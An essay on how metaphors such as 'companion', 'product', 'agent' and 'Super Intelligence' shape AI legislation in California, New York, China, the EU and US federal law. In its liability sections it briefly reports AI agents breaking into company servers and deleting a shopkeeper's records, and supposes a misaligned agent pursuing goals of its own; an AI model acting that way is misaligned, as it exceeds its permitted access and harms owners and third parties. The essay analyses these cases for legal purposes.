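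The law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes video-game characters that can't discuss mental health, sex or anything else outside the game, and voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

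New York enacted its own law a few months earlier, as part of a budget bill. According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it has been in force since 5 November 2025, and companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum considers California's definition slightly broader, because New York's also refers to keeping a user's history and sending unsolicited prompts.

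China's internet regulator published draft rules on "human-like interactive services" in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and communication style and interact with people emotionally. It would have barred companies from designing services to replace people's social lives or make them dependent, which goes further than either American law.

| Duty | California | New York | China's draft |
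|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to a machine | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and always for known minors | All users, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | All users, with a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use |
| Respond to a risk of suicide | A published protocol, including referral to a crisis service | A protocol for detecting the risk and referring the user to a crisis service | A human takes over the conversation |
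| Protect children | Reminders to take a break every three hours; measures against sexual content | No separate duty | A guardian's consent for emotional companionship |

The companion metaphor in these definitions helps determine whom the laws protect. An employee who tells a technical-support bot that he wants to die needs a crisis line as much as someone who tells a virtual girlfriend, but SB 243 requires a suicide protocol only for the virtual girlfriend. If legislators had started from the risk of suicide rather than the idea of a companion, they might have imposed that duty on every chatbot that lets people type freely. Or they might still have kept the exclusions to spare ordinary businesses the cost.

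The required notices fit the metaphor less well. New York's notice, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026), must state that the user "is not communicating with a human". This would help someone deceived into thinking the app is human. But most people who confide in a companion app already know that it is software, and the reminder may not change how they respond to it.

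### Why legislators acted on companion chatbots

Companies sold "AI companions" for years before any American state regulated them, so the word "companion" alone evidently didn't prompt regulation. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, and New York passed a law the following spring. California's governor signed SB 243 less than two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes the bipartisan support for regulating children's access to chatbots as a response to lawsuits of this kind. SB 243 had broad support, with votes of 33 to 3 in California's Senate and 59 to 1 in its Assembly (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025).

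Another explanation is that the drafters could extend a familiar kind of law, child protection, to a new product without first deciding what sort of thing a chatbot is. The official summary of SB 243 begins with California's existing requirements for social media companies to deal with cyberbullying, and with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will receive the new reports.

The companion metaphor is more visible in the bill's stated purpose. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, describes that purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to users who talk about self-harm. Manipulation is a typical worry about a false friend. But the final law does much more about suicide than about manipulation. Legislators removed an earlier version's restriction on rewards at unpredictable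 intervals, a technique that can keep people hooked on an app, though the bill was still about "companion chatbots".

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which also regulated "companion chatbots". It would have kept them from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology companies had campaigned against it, and Newsom objected that it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Both bills used the companion metaphor, so the metaphor can't explain why he signed one and vetoed the other. The cost to the industry and the breadth of the restrictions are better explanations.

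The word may still have helped legislators to see a chatbot's warmth as a danger in itself. To show that the wording came first, a researcher would need a sequence of events something like this:

1. A legislator describes chatbots as companions in a dated draft or hearing, before the first widely reported death or lawsuit.
2. The draft contains duties that follow from the description, such as limits on simulated affection, and that existing child-protection law wouldn't have suggested.
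3. Those duties survive into the final law.
4. A state with similar lawsuits and similar lobbying, but a bill that describes the systems differently, passes a law without those duties.

An amendment could be even better evidence. If a committee replaced "companion" with "chatbot" and then extended the suicide protocol to customer-service bots, with no new incident or lobbying in between, the change in wording may well have caused the extension. Such evidence would be hard to find in New York's companion law, because legislators voted on it as part of a budget bill, and it is hard to infer their views on any one part from their votes on the whole.

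### Software as a product in Europe

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Lawyers had long argued about whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software. Member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

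The directive treats a product as more than a simple tool. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The drafters evidently had in mind the unintended harm that the tool metaphor leaves out.

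The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes data used for work, so the shopkeeper whose business records an AI agent deleted would have to seek compensation for them under other law. Hugging Face would also have to rely on other law for the break-in at its servers, because it is a company.

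Information is not a product under the directive either, although software is. A person made ill by a chatbot's weight-loss plan would argue that the chatbot was defective, and the company would reply that the plan was only information, like a diet in a book. European courts may therefore face much the same problem as the Florida judge in *Garcia*, who had to distinguish an app from the expressions within it.

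In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue for carelessness. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the directive would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

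Existing law explains this more simply than the appeal of the product metaphor does. Every member state already had product liability law based on the 1985 directive, so the new one updated familiar rules. The AI Liability Directive would have interfered with national negligence rules, which differ widely, and it met opposition from industry. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025 to classify AI systems as products in federal law, but American lawmakers have since turned to liability for what the systems do.

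### Agents that act and developers who pay

The clearest example is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic House members, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The clause treats the model as something that acts but assigns it none of the liability. If the draft became law and an AI agent broke into a company's server, the company could sue the agent's developer without showing that anyone there intended the break-in.

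Such a rule would make blame leakage less likely, because the system's conduct would count as the developer's. But developers don't control every decision that makes a system dangerous. If a hospital connects a model to all its records and lets it delete files without approval, the hospital created much of the danger. A fair version of the rule would let the developer recover some of the damages it pays from a careless deployer.

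Companies were selling agents well before these proposals, so recent incidents explain the timing better than the word "agent" does. The sponsors published their plan on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), after a summer and autumn of reports about agents breaking into computers. In October another Democrat, Lori Trahan, had proposed the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

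Loose wording could cause trouble in a statute. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators want makers and users to be liable for the "misuse" of advanced models, partly to prevent attacks by "rogue AI agents". Such an attack is usually a case of misalignment, because no person chose it. A statute that imposed liability only for misuse could therefore miss the attacks that worried the senators.

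#### Laws against AI personhood

American states including Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to things such as animals and natural features. These laws make little immediate difference, since no American court treats an AI system as a legal person. They do prevent a future court from holding a system itself liable, but denying personhood doesn't establish who should pay instead.

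A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company. It would generally hold the owner or user responsible for any harm, and the developer only for something like a defect. The bill treats AI almost purely as a tool, and it has the usual weakness of that metaphor, since a careful user could have to pay for an action they neither wanted nor foresaw. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also refuse to hold the model itself responsible, but they would hold the developer liable, so agreeing that AI is not a person does little to settle who should be liable.

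The European Parliament considered the opposite approach in 2017, when it adopted a resolution on robotics that opened with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. The resolution asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 Parliament itself decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality, so the metaphor never became law.

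### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order is a useful test of the effect of wording because it changed the term but not what it refers to. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order uses the existing federal definition of AI. The order applies to official letters, websites, reports and similar documents, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

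The order's official justification is accuracy. It claims that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump's own explanation was that "artificial" made the intelligence "sound fake", according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026).

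There was probably a commercial and political reason too. Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash against AI and data centres. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had started calling data centres "super intelligence factories".

The new name could easily work against that aim. "Artificial" may suggest an imitation, like artificial flowers, whereas "super" suggests something beyond human ability. AI risk researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system that people might be unable to control. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP that "super" seemed "far more worrisome". Trump himself has said that the technology "might be too super".

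Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, criticised the new name in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) the day before Trump signed the order, after the president had promoted the name at the United Nations. Sinha also criticises the old name. John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a funding proposal, largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, and Sinha thinks the choice has led people to measure computers against human minds ever since. Sinha argues that such terms misdirect public concern and "derail legal and policy frameworks".

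The first half of that argument is plausible but needs evidence about readers. The order is so far a poor example of the second half. Trump adopted a very grand metaphor, but the scope of federal law did not change, because legislators had defined AI by what it does.

#### Effects on opinion and official language

The public hasn't adopted the name. Lawler cites a YouGov poll from the week of the order in which 53% thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Two months later, people in every state were still searching for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence", according to *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026).

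These figures measure popularity, not whether the name changes anyone's opinion of the risks. A pollster could test that by asking half the respondents about "AI" and the other half the same questions about "SI". Even then, the results might reflect opinions of Trump, who imposed the term "Super Intelligence". Democrats may respond less favorably to the term because of him, and Republicans more favorably. His influence on the results would have been smaller in August.

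Officials have mostly complied, but inconsistently. Giella found a State Department page that describes the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the old term.

Some companies told Lawler that they would say "SI" when dealing with the federal government, and others doubted that the term would spread further. Companies have reason to be careful, since Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". Anyone who counts metaphors in federal documents will find a sudden change in autumn 2026. That change will mostly reflect officials following an order, and it won't be evidence that they started to think about the technology differently. Smaller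 changes in wording should be read with the same caution, because civil servants often copy a minister's vocabulary and lobbyists copy a civil servant's.

### Reading metaphors in legislation

Researchers have done little systematic work on metaphors in AI legislation. In *Human like or a tool?*, Reed (2025) proposes comparing the EU's AI Act with the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The study would look for "human-like" and "tool" metaphors and examine how they shape the treatment of accountability and liability. The paper describes research in progress and reports no results.

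The definitions in the two acts show how difficult this will be. The American definition, which Trump's order kept, appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. It describes a "machine-based system" that works towards "human-defined objectives", which sounds like a tool, but its next sentence describes systems that "perceive" their environments, as if they were animals or people. A coder would have to put the same definition in both categories.

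The European definition refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives" and to varying levels of autonomy, and California used similar wording in SB 243. The difference could matter if a misaligned agent developed a goal of its own. A company might argue that the agent was no longer pursuing "human-defined objectives" and so fell outside the American definition. That argument would probably fail, since people had given the agent its original task, but it would be harder to make under the European wording.

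The American and EU definitions of AI differ because they closely follow different versions of a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Congress used the older version, and the EU used the 2023 revision, which removed the words "human-defined". The difference is therefore not evidence that Americans see AI as a tool and Europeans see it as an agent. The acts also have different purposes, since the American act mainly coordinates research and has little need to cover liability, while the AI Act imposes duties on companies. Comparing the companion laws of several American states would be a fairer test of whether such views affect legal language, because those laws address the same problem.

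Trump's order may yet be a case where the wording came first. It also required his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, along with any changes to the definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculates that the proposal was due on 28 November. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that Congress will use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near superintelligence.

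If Congress redefined the technology in that narrower sense and substituted the new term throughout federal law, some statutes might no longer cover simple programs that screen job applicants. Researchers could then trace the change in the law from a speech to an order, a draft definition, and a vote. They would still have to rule out the possibility that the administration wanted narrower laws from the start and chose the term to suit that goal.
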